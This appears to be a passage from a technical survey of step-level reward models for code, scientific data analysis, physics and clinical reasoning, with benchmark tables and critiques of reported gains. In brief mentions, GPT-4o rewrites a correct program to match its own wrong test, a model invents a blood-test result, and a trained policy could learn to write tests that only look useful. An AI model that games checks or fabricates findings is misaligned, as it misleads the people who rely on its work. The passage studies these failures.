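Every model improved when it was given correct tests but got worse when it used tests it had written itself. Detailed feedback from those tests hurt more than a pass-or-fail verdict alone, since a wrong expected output gives the model a specific but incorrect result to aim for. In one example, GPT-4o had written a correct program, but its test expected 1 where the right answer was 4, and it changed the program to fit the test. When it saw only the execution trace, it did not change the program.

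How much a failed test reveals also depends on how often the programs are correct. Suppose a model's tests reject every faulty program but also wrongly reject 30% of the correct ones. On 100 easy exercises with 90 correct programs, 37 programs fail, and 27 of those are correct. On 100 hard exercises with 30 correct programs, 79 fail, and only 9 of those are correct. Chen and colleagues similarly found that most programs that failed the models' own tests on HumanEval and MBPP were correct, but on the harder LiveCodeBench a failure usually meant a faulty program.

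GPT-4o's own tests helped it on LiveCodeBench problems of medium difficulty. Its score rose from 33.1% to 40.0% with the verdict alone and to 38.3% with details, but only to 34.9% with traces. The other three models gained nothing overall on LiveCodeBench from either kind of test feedback, and about half a point from traces. Traces were therefore the safer kind of feedback for these models, but they rarely helped much. Most gains from traces were under two points, and some scores fell, because a model that reads a trace still has to work out what the values should have been.

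Chen and colleagues expected traces to become more useful as models got better at reasoning about code. That improvement should also make self-written tests more accurate, and these experiments can't show which effect is larger in 2026 models.

### Traces while the program is being written

*Execution Guided Line-by-Line Code Generation* (Lavon, Katz and Wolf, 2025) uses execution traces before the program is complete. Each time the model starts a new line, it drafts three possible continuations of a few lines each. A fragment often won't run as it stands, so the system first adds a placeholder at the end and, if that fails, removes lines from the bottom until the rest is valid Python. It then runs each fragment on the available tests and puts the traces into the prompt, without labelling any fragment as right or wrong.

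The model then predicts the next token twice, once with the traces in its prompt and once without. The system combines the two predictions:

log p = log p(without traces) + γ · [log p(with traces) − log p(without traces)]

If γ is 0, the traces have no effect, and if it is 1, the model uses the prompt with traces. A value of 3 exaggerates the difference the traces make. For example, if a token has a probability of 0.2 without traces and 0.4 with them, γ = 3 multiplies the original 0.2 by 2³, which gives 1.6. The system then rescales the results for all tokens so that they add up to 1, and the token becomes much more likely to be chosen.

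The scores rose sharply. MBPP-ET and HumanEval-ET are versions of the two benchmarks with additional, harder tests.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary prompting | With execution guidance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, MBPP | 49.4 | 83.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, MBPP-ET | 42.6 | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3, MBPP | 82.8 | 96.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3, MBPP-ET | 64.8 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, HumanEval-ET | 79.2 | 87.2 |
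| DeepSeek-V3, CodeContests | 41.8 | 58.2 |

Much of the gain on MBPP probably comes from repeated attempts. The system tries up to 192 combinations of settings (six sampling temperatures, four continuation lengths, four values of γ and two prompts) and returns the first program that passes the available tests, while ordinary prompting gets one attempt. The small model's gain shrinks from 33.8 points on MBPP to 17.2 on MBPP-ET, so many of its additional successes passed the available tests but failed the harder ones in MBPP-ET.

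Lavon and colleagues better isolated what the traces contribute by keeping the search and changing only the trace. When the trace recorded only the final values of the variables, the small model scored 76.4% on MBPP and 51.2% on MBPP-ET, 6.8 and 8.6 points lower than with the full trace. The intermediate values themselves therefore helped, at least for a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

This method also needs tests, and even published tests contain mistakes. Lavon and colleagues found that nine of the 17 MBPP problems DeepSeek-V3 failed had invalid tests, and that the model's programs for those nine were correct. Their own example prompt includes a test that expects "c" as the first non-repeated letter of "aabc", when the answer is "b".

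### Function tests checked against a known solution

One remedy for wrong tests is to start from a program that works and discard every test that it fails. Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, do this for single functions. Their method, STEP-KTODER, makes its labels as follows:

1. A model with 32 billion parameters rewrites a known solution as several functions. The rewrite is kept only if it still passes the original tests.
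2. The same model writes tests for each function. A test must call the function, depend on its output and pass on the known solution.
3. The policy receives the program with the functions emptied out, and fills them in. It makes eight attempts per problem.
4. Each function from an attempt goes into the known solution in place of the original, and the computer runs its tests. The function gets the label 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

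About 83% of the functions suitable for testing had at least one valid test, and the rest got no label. To check how sensitive the tests were, Nechnech and colleagues made small changes to the known functions, such as flipping a comparison, and the tests caught 92.6% of the changes.

In a second, more direct check, Nechnech and colleagues took failing programs in which some functions were labelled good and others bad, and replaced the bad ones with the versions from the known solution. This repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions labelled good repaired 1.2%. They also asked GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict from the code and the tests whether each function would pass. It correctly judged 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones, and training on its labels gave worse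 results than training on labels from running the code.

The labels enter training through KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization), a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. For each program it compares the policy with a frozen copy of the policy from before training:

r = log [ P_policy(program) / P_frozen(program) ]

loss = 1 − σ(β(r − z)) for a good program, and 1 − σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one

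σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, z measures how far the policy has drifted overall from the frozen copy, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts. Lowering the loss makes good programs more likely and bad ones less likely. STEP-KTODER computes the same loss for the text of each labelled function, divides the sum by the number of functions n, and adds the result to the loss for the whole program.

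By Nechnech and colleagues' own formula, this still makes the sound functions of a failing program less likely, but more slowly than the faulty one, although they describe it as preserving the sound functions and penalising only the faulty one. In a failing program with four functions, one of them faulty, the loss for the whole program starts by pushing down the likelihood of all four with equal force, say 1. The loss for each function adds a push of 0.25, down for the faulty function and up for the sound ones. The net downward force at the start of training is therefore 1.25 on the faulty function and 0.75 on each sound one.

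The gains over KTO without function labels were small. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on the two hardest benchmarks.

| Policy and benchmark | Before training | KTO on results only | With function labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, BigCodeBench Hard | 5.4 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, LiveCodeBench | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, BigCodeBench Hard | 10.1 | 11.5 | 12.8 |
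| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, LiveCodeBench | 10.0 | 11.6 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, BigCodeBench Hard | 10.8 | 12.2 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, LiveCodeBench | 12.7 | 12.7 | 13.1 |

The improvements of up to 27% in the paper's introduction are relative gains over the 3-billion-parameter policy before training. Compared with KTO, the policy solves two more of the 148 problems on BigCodeBench Hard. Nechnech and colleagues repeated this policy's training with three random seeds, and function labels helped each time on both hard benchmarks, by about 1.5 points on average. The labels made almost no difference on the five other benchmarks.

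When trained on function labels alone, without the loss for the whole program, the same policy scored 10.0% on BigCodeBench Hard, below ordinary KTO. One reason is that a valid test can still miss errors. In a problem about matching left and right shoes, the only surviving test for a function used an empty list. An incorrect program passed it, and both its functions got good labels.

In 1,397 of the training examples for this policy, the whole program passed the benchmark's tests although one of its functions failed its own tests. In one example, a scheduling program left a term out of a maximum, and the benchmark's tests never used an input where the term mattered. The function tests caught defects that the whole-program tests missed, and when Nechnech and colleagues ignored these cases in training, nearly all the benefit of function labels disappeared.

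Like Ye and colleagues' method of altering single lines, this method needs a known solution, which must also divide sensibly into functions. The hardest competition problems dropped out of the training data. Here too, a correct function can fail because it doesn't fit the known solution, but testing functions inside the policy's own program gave the same label 89.4% of the time.

### Predicting the result instead of running the code

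Running tests is quick for a short exercise but slow for a large software project, which may have to be rebuilt first. Bruches and colleagues trained a model, RM-RF, to predict three things about a new test from the text of the code alone: whether it runs successfully along with the existing tests, whether it executes lines that no earlier test reached, and whether it catches artificial bugs that the earlier tests missed. The training labels came from running about 20,000 tests in Java, Python and Go.

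The best version, with 7 billion parameters, reached an average F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines the share of the model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds, and guessing between two equally common answers scores about 0.5. On tests that newer models wrote for unfamiliar projects, the same version scored 0.55 to 0.57 on the first question, depending on the language.

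Bruches and colleagues argue that the predictions are still close enough to use in place of execution. For tests written by GPT-5, RM-RF predicted that 33% would be useful, and running them showed that 36% were. But the errors in different languages cancelled out. In Go it predicted 41% when the true share was 67%, and in Java 27% when it was 7%. Predicting took under three hours, while running the tests took several days. The predictions may be good enough to sort a large pile of candidate tests before running the best. Nobody had yet used them as a reward in training, where a policy could learn to write tests that only look useful.

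The first question can also mislabel good tests because of how it defines correctness. A test counts as correct if the existing code passes it, so a test that exposes a bug in that code fails and gets a bad label.

### Code that passes its tests and is still unsafe

Security flaws are the clearest example of what running code can miss. Suppose a login function builds its database query by pasting in the user's name as text. It works for "alice" and "bob", the trace shows the expected query each time, and every ordinary test passes. But an attacker can enter database code instead of a name and make the query return every account. Running the function reveals this only if the tester tries such an input. Even then, the test will pass if its expected output comes from a known solution with the same flaw.

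Other weaknesses don't appear in any output. A program might scramble stored passwords with MD5, an old method that computers can now calculate billions of times a second. The program would accept the right password and reject wrong ones in every test, but someone who stole the stored data could guess the passwords quickly. A search like ORPS, which rewards speed and short code, would tend to select MD5 over a safer method that is deliberately slow.

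A step label for security needs a source other than ordinary tests, such as a library of known attacks, a program that scans code for dangerous patterns, or an expert reviewer. All three draw on knowledge about attackers that is in neither the task description nor the trace. Scientific data analysis poses a similar problem, because a script can run without errors and still calculate the wrong quantity.

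## The view that scientific steps must be checked with tools and data

Suppose an agent has to find the average nitrate level of a region's lakes, counting only those that contain fish. One table gives each lake's nitrate level in milligrams per litre. A second table has one row for each fish species in each lake.

| Lake | Nitrate | Rows in the second table |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | trout |
| B | 3 | perch |
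| C | 10 | trout, perch, pike, eel |

To leave out lakes without fish, the agent joins the two tables by lake name. The joined table has a row for each species in each lake, so lake C appears four times. The agent averages the nitrate column and gets (2 + 3 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10) / 6 = 7.5, but the average across the three lakes is 5.

This error is silent because the code runs without an error message. The same code would be correct if the second table had one row per lake, so nobody can tell whether it is right by reading the code alone. Running it again would produce the same 7.5. But a judge that opened the data would find three rows before the join and six after it. Some researchers conclude that a judge of scientific work has to inspect the data, recompute results and look up facts for itself.

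### A judge that inspects the data

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, built such a judge for agents that analyse data. At each step, the agent writes some reasoning and code, runs the code and reads the output. The researchers, at Zhejiang University and the Chinese technology company Ant Group, first tested three existing PRMs that judge steps without access to the data. They used the PRMs to choose among a large model's attempts at questions from DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, and none did better than majority voting.

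One reason was that the existing PRMs missed silent errors. In one case, the agent claimed to have drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone around planned roads on a map of deforestation. The program reported that it had saved the image, but the zone wasn't in it. The PRMs also often gave low scores to harmless failures, even when the agent went on to reach the right answer. For example, an agent that hasn't yet seen a file may guess the name of a column, get an error message, and then look up the right name. Qiu and colleagues call this a grounding error.

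Their own judge, DataPRM, has 4 billion parameters and works much like the agent it judges:

1. It receives the question and the agent's steps so far, along with its own scores and reasons for the earlier steps.
2. It writes code to test the latest step, for example by counting the rows of a joined table, and runs it in the agent's environment.
3. It reads the output and decides whether to test something else.
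4. When it has seen enough, it gives the step a score and a reason.

Its code can also send another model a question about an image or a document, and the answer could show that the risk zone is missing from the map.

The score has three possible values:

- 1 for a sound step that advances the analysis
- 0.5 for an error that the agent can correct after seeing the output, such as a wrong file path
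- 0 for an error that leads the analysis to a dead end, such as a basic flaw in its logic

The faulty join would get 0, because although an agent could in principle undo it, no error message would prompt the agent to do so. Suppose two attempts have four steps each. One begins with a wrong column name and recovers, so its steps score 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 0.875. The other contains the faulty join, so its steps score 1, 0, 1 and 1, an average of 0.75. If the judge could give only 0 or 1, and counted both errors as 0, the two attempts would tie at 0.75.

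Qiu and colleagues justify the middle value with a formula:

reward = ½ · G + ½ · I

G is 1 if the step makes progress towards the answer, and I is 1 if its output gives the agent useful information about the data. A step that uses a wrong column name makes no progress but reveals something about the file, so it gets 0.5. The formula would also give 0.5 to a step that makes progress without revealing anything new, but Qiu and colleagues avoid this by counting confirmation that the approach works as information.

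### How DataPRM got its labels, and what it achieved

The training questions came from scientific data-analysis files on GitHub. A model wrote many of the questions, and Qwen3-235B attempted each one four times. Qiu and colleagues kept a question only if the four final answers were not all the same, since disagreement meant that some attempts had probably gone wrong. Unlike rollout labels, this filter didn't require them to know the right answer.

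Qwen3-235B then made a first pass over the steps and described the errors it found. The researchers grouped similar errors, and human experts checked the explanations and added them to the instructions for another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which assigned the final scores. This produced more than 7,000 training examples. In 100 spot checks, DeepSeek's score matched the human one 86% of the time. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.83 with confusion between 0 and 1 penalised four times as heavily as confusion of either with 0.5.

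The table shows the percentage of tasks solved when each method chose among 16 attempts by Qwen3-235B. ScienceAgentBench contributed 78 data-analysis tasks drawn from scientific work.

| Method | Parameters | ScienceAgentBench | DABStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | none | 23.1 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 72 billion | 20.5 | 29.1 |
| GenPRM | 32 billion | 20.5 | 34.2 |
| ThinkPRM | 14 billion | 17.9 | 34.0 |
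| Qwen3-235B judging its own steps | 235 billion | 24.4 | 39.8 |
| DataPRM | 4 billion | 25.6 | 40.9 |

DataPRM came first on both benchmarks despite its small size, but it beat Qwen3-235B by only one task on ScienceAgentBench. Its lead over the PRMs without data access is much larger. Comparing versions of DataPRM on DABStep shows how much of that larger lead comes from looking at the data.

| Version of the judge | Choosing among 4 | Choosing among 16 |
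|---|---|---|
| Reasons in text only | 33.8 | 38.9 |
| Writes code over several turns, no access to the environment | 34.0 | 38.9 |
| Writes code over several turns, with access | 36.7 | 39.8 |
| The same, with the three-valued score | 37.1 | 40.9 |

With 16 attempts to choose from, giving DataPRM access to the data added about one point, and the three-valued score added about another. The text-only version beat GenPRM by nearly five points, so most of DataPRM's lead over the general PRMs must come from something else, probably its training on data analysis. With four attempts, access to the data added nearly three points. These results support the view that a judge should inspect the data, but doing so helps less than the comparison with other PRMs suggests.

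Inspection also takes time. For each check, DataPRM used about three times as many tokens as GenPRM and took 25 seconds instead of 15. Running checks in parallel reduced DataPRM's average time to 3.3 seconds.

Qiu and colleagues then used DataPRM in reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter policy:

total reward = ½ · final result + ½ · average step score

If DataPRM's score for the last step disagreed with the final result, the result replaced the score. An attempt with step scores of 1, 0.5, 1 and 1 earns a total reward of 0.94 if its answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, the last score becomes 0 and the total drops to 0.31, so good-looking steps can't make up for a failure. The policy trained with these rewards reached 78.7% on DABench and 64.8% on TableBench, two sets of questions about data, and beat a policy trained on results alone. The results-only policy stopped improving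 after about 200 training steps, when its outputs had become less varied. Adding step scores kept the outputs more varied, and the reward continued to rise.

### Learning from tools without running them

Some scientific tools are too slow to run every time a judge scores a step. BLAST, for example, often takes minutes to search large databases for proteins similar to a given one. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, Shanghai AI Lab and other institutions, therefore used tools to make the training labels but not to judge new steps.

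Their training data consist of 17,818 worked answers to questions in biology, chemistry, physics, earth science and general science. The models that wrote them could search the web or run Python code with scientific packages, such as RDKit for molecules, Biopython for genetic and protein sequences, and SymPy for algebra. Each step then received a label in two stages:

1. A search that returned nothing, or code that crashed or ran for more than 300 seconds, got 0.
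2. The remaining steps got rollout labels, with 1 for a step if a large enough share of the completions reached the known answer. During these completions, a language model also checked whether the tool suited the problem, whether its inputs were right, and whether the reasoning used its output correctly.

The rollout labels again depend on the model that completes the task. The first stage gives a wrong column name a score of 0, although DataPRM treats this kind of failure as useful exploration.

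The trained judge, Sci-PRM, has 8 billion parameters. It classifies a proposed step, including any code, as valid or invalid before the code runs. In one example, a script would have submitted a protein to an online service and tried to read the reply as structured data, but the service returns a plain job number. Sci-PRM rejected the script, while the model it was built from accepted it.

Zhao and colleagues compared this kind of judgement with running the tools, on steps about proteins and molecules:

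| Judge | Accuracy | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|
| Original 8-billion-parameter model | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| The same model, running the code | 0.86 | 283 |
| Sci-PRM, reading the code | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The Sci-PRM paper describes an accuracy of 0.76 as close to 0.86, but accuracy is misleading here. Only about a quarter of the steps were valid, so a judge that rejected every step would score about 0.75. Sci-PRM did approve 56% of the valid steps, but nearly half of the steps it approved were invalid. Running the tools is much better if one can wait nearly five minutes per check.

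Steps that used tools were hard for every model Zhao and colleagues tested. Sci-PRM's F1 score on these steps was 0.56 overall, 0.85 in physics and 0.49 in chemistry. Two smaller commercial models, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5-Mini, scored 0.56 and 0.53. On steps without tools, Sci-PRM and GPT-5-Mini both scored 0.83.

A separate test used citations that models had found by searching. Some were false, such as one for a paper on winds around Antarctica that gave the DOI (the permanent identifier of a publication) of a study of water vapour. Sci-PRM caught 88% of the false citations and GPT-5-Mini caught 87%, but Sci-PRM accepted 54% of the genuine ones and GPT-5-Mini only 18%. The instructions for this test gave the judge the citation but no register for looking up the DOI, which would show which paper it belongs to.

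Sci-PRM also helped Qwen3-VL-8B, a model of the same size, answer questions. The table gives scores in percent. "Perfect choice" is the score the model would get if a judge always picked a correct answer when there was one.

| Subject | One attempt | Majority of 8 | Chosen by Sci-PRM | Perfect choice | Trained on results | Trained with Sci-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth science | 49.2 | 49.6 | 51.7 | 55.7 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
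| Laboratory protocols | 61.0 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 74.6 | 68.7 | 69.6 |
| Chemistry | 60.1 | 64.7 | 66.2 | 72.8 | 65.2 | 68.9 |
| Proteins and molecules | 37.5 | 42.1 | 44.2 | 56.7 | 40.2 | 54.6 |

When used to select answers, Sci-PRM beat majority voting by about two points in each subject. When used as a training reward, it beat an outcome reward alone by one to four points in three subjects and by 14 points on proteins and molecules. Zhao and colleagues attribute the large gain to the long reasoning these questions need. Another possible reason is that the outcome reward required an exact match with the reference answer, so it would reject a correct description of a protein that used different words.

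### When several derivations are valid

A physicist can often derive the same result in several ways, so a judge that compares a solution line by line with a reference solution will mark down valid steps that merely differ from it. *PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from a separate group based mainly at Stanford and Tsinghua universities, handles this by turning the reference solution into a graph. Each formula is a point, with arrows leading to it from the formulas it depends on.

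For example, a block of mass m slides from rest down a frictionless ramp of height h and runs along level ground into a spring of stiffness k. How far does it compress the spring, and how long does that take? A reference solution might contain five formulas:

1. v = √(2gh), the speed at the bottom
2. ½mv² = ½kx², energy conservation at the spring
3. x = √(2mgh/k), the compression
4. T = 2π√(m/k), the period of a block on a spring
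5. t = (π/2)√(m/k), a quarter of that period

Formula 3 depends on 1 and 2, while formula 5 depends only on 4. A student could skip the speed altogether, write mgh = ½kx² and arrive at formula 3. The scoring rule gives credit for every reference formula that the student wrote and for everything it depends on:

score = (formulas matched + formulas they depend on) / all formulas in the reference

Each formula counts once. Compare this with giving credit only for exact matches, and with giving credit for everything up to the last match:

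| The student's only match | Exact matches | Everything up to the match | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula 3 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Formula 5 | 1/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |

The graph gives the student who found only the time no credit for the compression.

A program decides whether two formulas match. It first replaces constants and units with standard forms. Then it picks one variable at random, gives the others random values between 2 and 20, solves both equations for the chosen variable and compares the solutions. The formulas count as equivalent if the solutions agree in at least 10 of up to 40 such trials and disagree in none. The values are positive because some physical formulas agree only for positive quantities such as lengths.

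Zhao and colleagues prove that only their rule credits every match and everything a match depends on, and nothing else. This result follows almost directly from the conditions, and it doesn't show that a student who reached a formula understood what came before it. A student could write v = √(gh), which is wrong, make a second mistake that cancels the first, and still get full credit for the first three formulas. The rule also gives no credit to a sound alternative derivation that fails before reaching any formula in the reference.

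To test the method, Zhao and colleagues had two physics experts score each of 70 solutions by DeepSeek-V3, and a third expert settled large differences. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The graph method reached 0.35, compared with 0.29 for a language model that marked each solution right or wrong and 0.21 for the step scorer from *PhysReason* (2025), an earlier physics benchmark. Leaving ties aside, 0.35 means the method ordered about two in three pairs of solutions as the experts did. This is modest agreement, and 70 solutions are too few to establish that the graph method is better than right-or-wrong marking.

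### Errors of calculation, fact and method

A scientific step can go wrong in its calculation, its facts or its method. The faulty join is a calculation error, because it made the agent's code average six rows instead of the three lakes the agent meant to average. A false citation or a wrong boiling point is a factual error. A method error is a correct calculation that doesn't answer the question, such as one that treats a heavily damped pendulum as frictionless.

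| System | Calculation | Fact | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataPRM | Recomputes the result from the data | Checks claims about the files and the documents supplied with them | Catches a violation of written instructions, but otherwise depends on the model's own judgement |
| Sci-PRM | Predicts from the text whether the code is right | Judges citations and claims from what it learned in training | Tends to reject methods that led to wrong answers in its training data |
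| PRISM-Physics | Compares formulas with the reference | Notices a wrong fact only if it changes a formula | Withholds credit if the method changes the formulas, even when the method is sound |

Method errors are common. Zhao and colleagues classified the first errors in six models' physics solutions and found that three types dominated: wrong conditions or assumptions, mistakes in derivation or computation, and a wrong model of the physical process. Two of the three concern method. *PhysReason* also lists calculation as only one of four main weaknesses, alongside applying theorems, understanding the physical process and analysing its conditions.

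Step labels for these errors should ideally come from people who do such research, but models supplied most of the labels for DataPRM and Sci-PRM. The 100 spot checks on DataPRM compared a model with human experts but did not compare the experts with one another. The physics experts scored whole solutions, and PRISM-Physics leaves out questions that need an answer in words, such as whether an equilibrium is stable.

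The lake example shows why it matters how far scientists agree. Suppose lakes A, B and C have nitrate levels of 2, 3 and 10 and hold 6, 3 and 1 million cubic metres of water. The average nitrate level per lake is 5, but the average over all the water is (6 · 2 + 3 · 3 + 1 · 10) / 10 = 3.1. A tool can confirm both numbers, but it can't determine which one the researcher needed. That depends on whether the study is about lakes as habitats or about the region's water supply, and two competent scientists might choose differently. If a benchmark lists 5 as the answer, rollout labels will mark the steps towards 3.1 as wrong. A judge can do better where a field has written down its accepted methods, as medicine often has in clinical guidelines.

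## The view that clinical steps must agree with medical evidence

Some researchers judge each step of clinical reasoning against established medical knowledge, as recorded in guidelines, textbooks and published studies, because judging by results can rank a careless doctor above a careful one. For example, a careless doctor might prescribe amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, without asking about allergies, and the patient might recover. A careful doctor might ask about allergies and prescribe the drug that the guideline recommends, but the patient might have a rare reaction that nobody could have foreseen.

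Language models can be careless in the same way and still get the answer right. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a solution to an exam question that includes a made-up blood-test result at step 5, uses it in steps 8 and 9, and still reaches the correct diagnosis, a tumour called an immature teratoma. Rollout labels would probably mark step 5 as correct, because the solution reaches the right answer from there. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) point out that rollouts can also mark a sound early step as wrong, as they do in code.

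### Deciding what a step is

A worked solution in mathematics already comes in lines, but a medical document may have no obvious steps. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation*, had to define them before they could label any. The researchers, at Mayo Clinic Health System and the University of Illinois, wanted to check the notes that a model writes from a conversation between doctor and patient. They worked on the part that lists the patient's problems and the plan for each. Drawing on physicians' advice, they chose these steps:

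- the description of each problem
- every sentence written under it
- a completeness check at the end of each problem, and another for the whole list
- a mark for overall quality at the end of the note

Without the completeness checks, the PRM could favour a short note that contains no false sentences but leaves out half the plan. One note about a neck strain omitted the MRI scan the doctor had ordered, and the PRM gave the completeness check for that problem a score of 0.11.

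To make training data, the researchers had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro write sentences that were factually wrong, made up or unhelpfully vague. They swapped these into good notes and also deleted sentences or whole problems at random. This gave 9,680 faulty notes from 1,272 conversations, and the position of every faulty step was known.

The resulting PRM, with 8 billion parameters, picked the error-free note from among faulty versions in 98.8% of 80 test cases, compared with 93.8% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models did much worse at choosing which of three notes physicians preferred. The PRM was right in 56.2% of cases (45 of 80) and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 50.0%, where guessing would give 33%. The 56.2% is probably an overestimate, because Wang and colleagues trained many variants, one of which scored only 35.0%, and picked the one that scored best on these same cases.

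These labels come from comparing a note with a conversation, so they can show that the note misreports the doctor's plan but not that the plan was medically unsound.

### Checking steps against retrieved documents

Med-PRM, which Yun and colleagues developed at Korea University, ETH Zürich and other institutions, compares steps with the medical literature. It gets its labels as follows:

1. A model writes 16 step-by-step solutions to each exam question.
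2. A search program looks for relevant medical documents, using the question and a correct solution as its query.
3. A large language model reads the question, the official answer, the documents and a solution, and marks each step as correct or incorrect.
4. A model with 8 billion parameters learns to predict these marks from the question, the documents and the solution, without seeing the official answer.

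The labelled data cost less than $20. Yun and colleagues report that their labels agreed with physicians' judgements more closely than rollout labels did. But the labelling model has access to the official answer, so its labels are not independent of the result and may favour any step that leads to that answer.

When Med-PRM evaluates new solutions, nobody knows which one is correct, so the document search uses a randomly chosen solution as its query. If that solution's diagnosis is wrong, some of the documents will probably be about the wrong disease too.

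Each solution's score is the score of its worst step. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. MedQA contains questions from medical licensing exams, DDXPlus questions require a diagnosis, and the AgentClinic column covers open-ended cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Both PRMs weight a vote among many solutions.

| Method | MedQA | DDXPlus | AgentClinic | Average of seven tests |
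|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one attempt | 70.9 | 68.8 | 35.8 | 64.8 |
| Earlier medical PRM with rollout labels | 75.6 | 74.6 | 55.0 | 71.1 |
| Med-PRM | 79.2 | 77.2 | 52.5 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, one attempt | 79.0 | 76.0 | 58.3 | 74.7 |
| o4-mini, one attempt | 94.0 | 79.8 | 76.7 | 87.1 |

Majority voting alone accounts for much of the improvement. On MedQA, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 67.2% in a single attempt, 75.0% with a plain majority vote and 79.2% with Med-PRM. Med-PRM added 4.2 points over the majority vote, or about 53 of the 1,273 questions. On the open-ended journal cases, it did slightly worse than the PRM with rollout labels.

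### Searching while judging

Med-PRM retrieves its documents once, before it judges individual steps. Suppose a solution recommends trimethoprim for a bladder infection in early pregnancy. Documents about bladder infections may not mention that doctors usually avoid this drug in the first months of pregnancy because it interferes with folate. A judge that searched again after reading the step could look up the drug's use in pregnancy and find the warning.

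*Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a judge, Med-TIV. It alternates between reasoning about a solution and searching a collection of medical textbooks and research abstracts until it is ready to decide. Med-TIV looks for faulty steps, but instead of scoring each step, it gives a single verdict on whether the solution contains an error, with a written critique.

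Its training uses Med-PRM's data without the step labels. In each of two rounds, the judge trains on 20,000 solutions, half of them labelled correct, and makes eight attempts at judging each one. An attempt earns a reward if it follows the required format and its verdict matches the label. Training excludes solutions that the judge gets right every time or wrong every time, because they give it nothing to learn from. Using a single label per solution keeps costs low, but the label doesn't show which step was wrong or whether a search was useful.

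Zhang and colleagues tested the judges on solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, with up to 32 per question:

| Method | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU-Med | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 61.0 | 56.6 | 77.0 | 12.2 |
| Earlier medical PRM with rollout labels | 64.9 | 58.9 | 80.5 | 12.9 |
| Med-PRM | 70.0 | 62.4 | 81.0 | 13.5 |
| Med-TIV | 75.3 | 64.7 | 85.6 | 16.0 |

A plain majority vote scored 66.4% on MedQA. The PRM with rollout labels scored lower, while Med-PRM beat the majority vote by 3.6 points and Med-TIV beat it by 8.9.

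Another comparison by Zhang and colleagues suggests that the searches contributed little to Med-TIV's lead. Reinforcement learning without search raised Qwen2.5-7B's MedQA score by 8.6 points, and adding search raised it by another 0.9. With AlphaMed-7B, a medical model, the gains were 5.1 and 1.0 points. One point on MedQA is about 13 questions. Licensing exams mostly test established knowledge, much of which a model has already learned, so search might matter more for rare diseases or new treatments.

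Med-TIV's advantage also shrank with a stronger policy. For Qwen2.5-32B, majority voting reached 75.3% and Med-TIV 76.0%. Zhang and colleagues report that Med-TIV needs only four samples to match what earlier reward models achieve with 32, but this eightfold reduction covers only the generation of solutions and excludes the judge's searches.

### Errors that physicians checked

High exam scores don't show that a judge can find unsafe steps. To test this ability directly, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba took questions from seven medical datasets and paired each with a correct solution and a copy of that solution with errors added. Language models inserted the errors, a program checked which steps had changed, and 86 physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the result. The test set has 6,500 questions and 113,910 step labels, and another 6,870 questions are for training.

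Before inserting errors, the researchers marked the steps that mattered for the patient's safety and those that later steps depended on. They could then remove a check for drug allergies, for example, or delete the finding a diagnosis is based on. The 14 types of error also include ignoring the patient's circumstances, inventing a finding and considering too few possible diagnoses.

The main measure, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding faulty steps and one for recognising sound ones. A judge that approves every step scores 38.5. The table's last two columns give percentages of steps in the solutions with errors.

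| Judge | PRMScore | Faulty steps caught | Sound steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 79.0 | 74.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 82.5 | 69.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B (medical model) | 57.9 | 39.9 | 75.8 |
| Med-PRM | 56.1 | 83.8 | 39.9 |
| Meditron3-8B (medical model) | 46.8 | 9.7 | 96.4 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 39.0 | 85.7 | 15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B trained on the benchmark's training set | 86.6 | 75.7 | 95.2 |

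General models did better than small medical ones, and models newer than GPT-5.4 may do better still. Med-PRM caught more faulty steps than GPT-5.4 but rejected 60% of the sound ones. Such a model can help choose among solutions if it raises false alarms equally often in good and bad solutions, but a doctor reading its warnings would soon learn to ignore them. The best mathematics PRM scored 62.7 and caught only 31.7% of the faulty steps.

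The trained Qwen3-8B learned from errors made in the same way as those in the test, so its 86.6 says little about how well it would find the mistakes that models make on their own. Its results for different error types are more informative:

| Type of error | How it was made | Caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | Changing a number | 97.5 |
| Distraction | Inserting misleading information | 95.5 |
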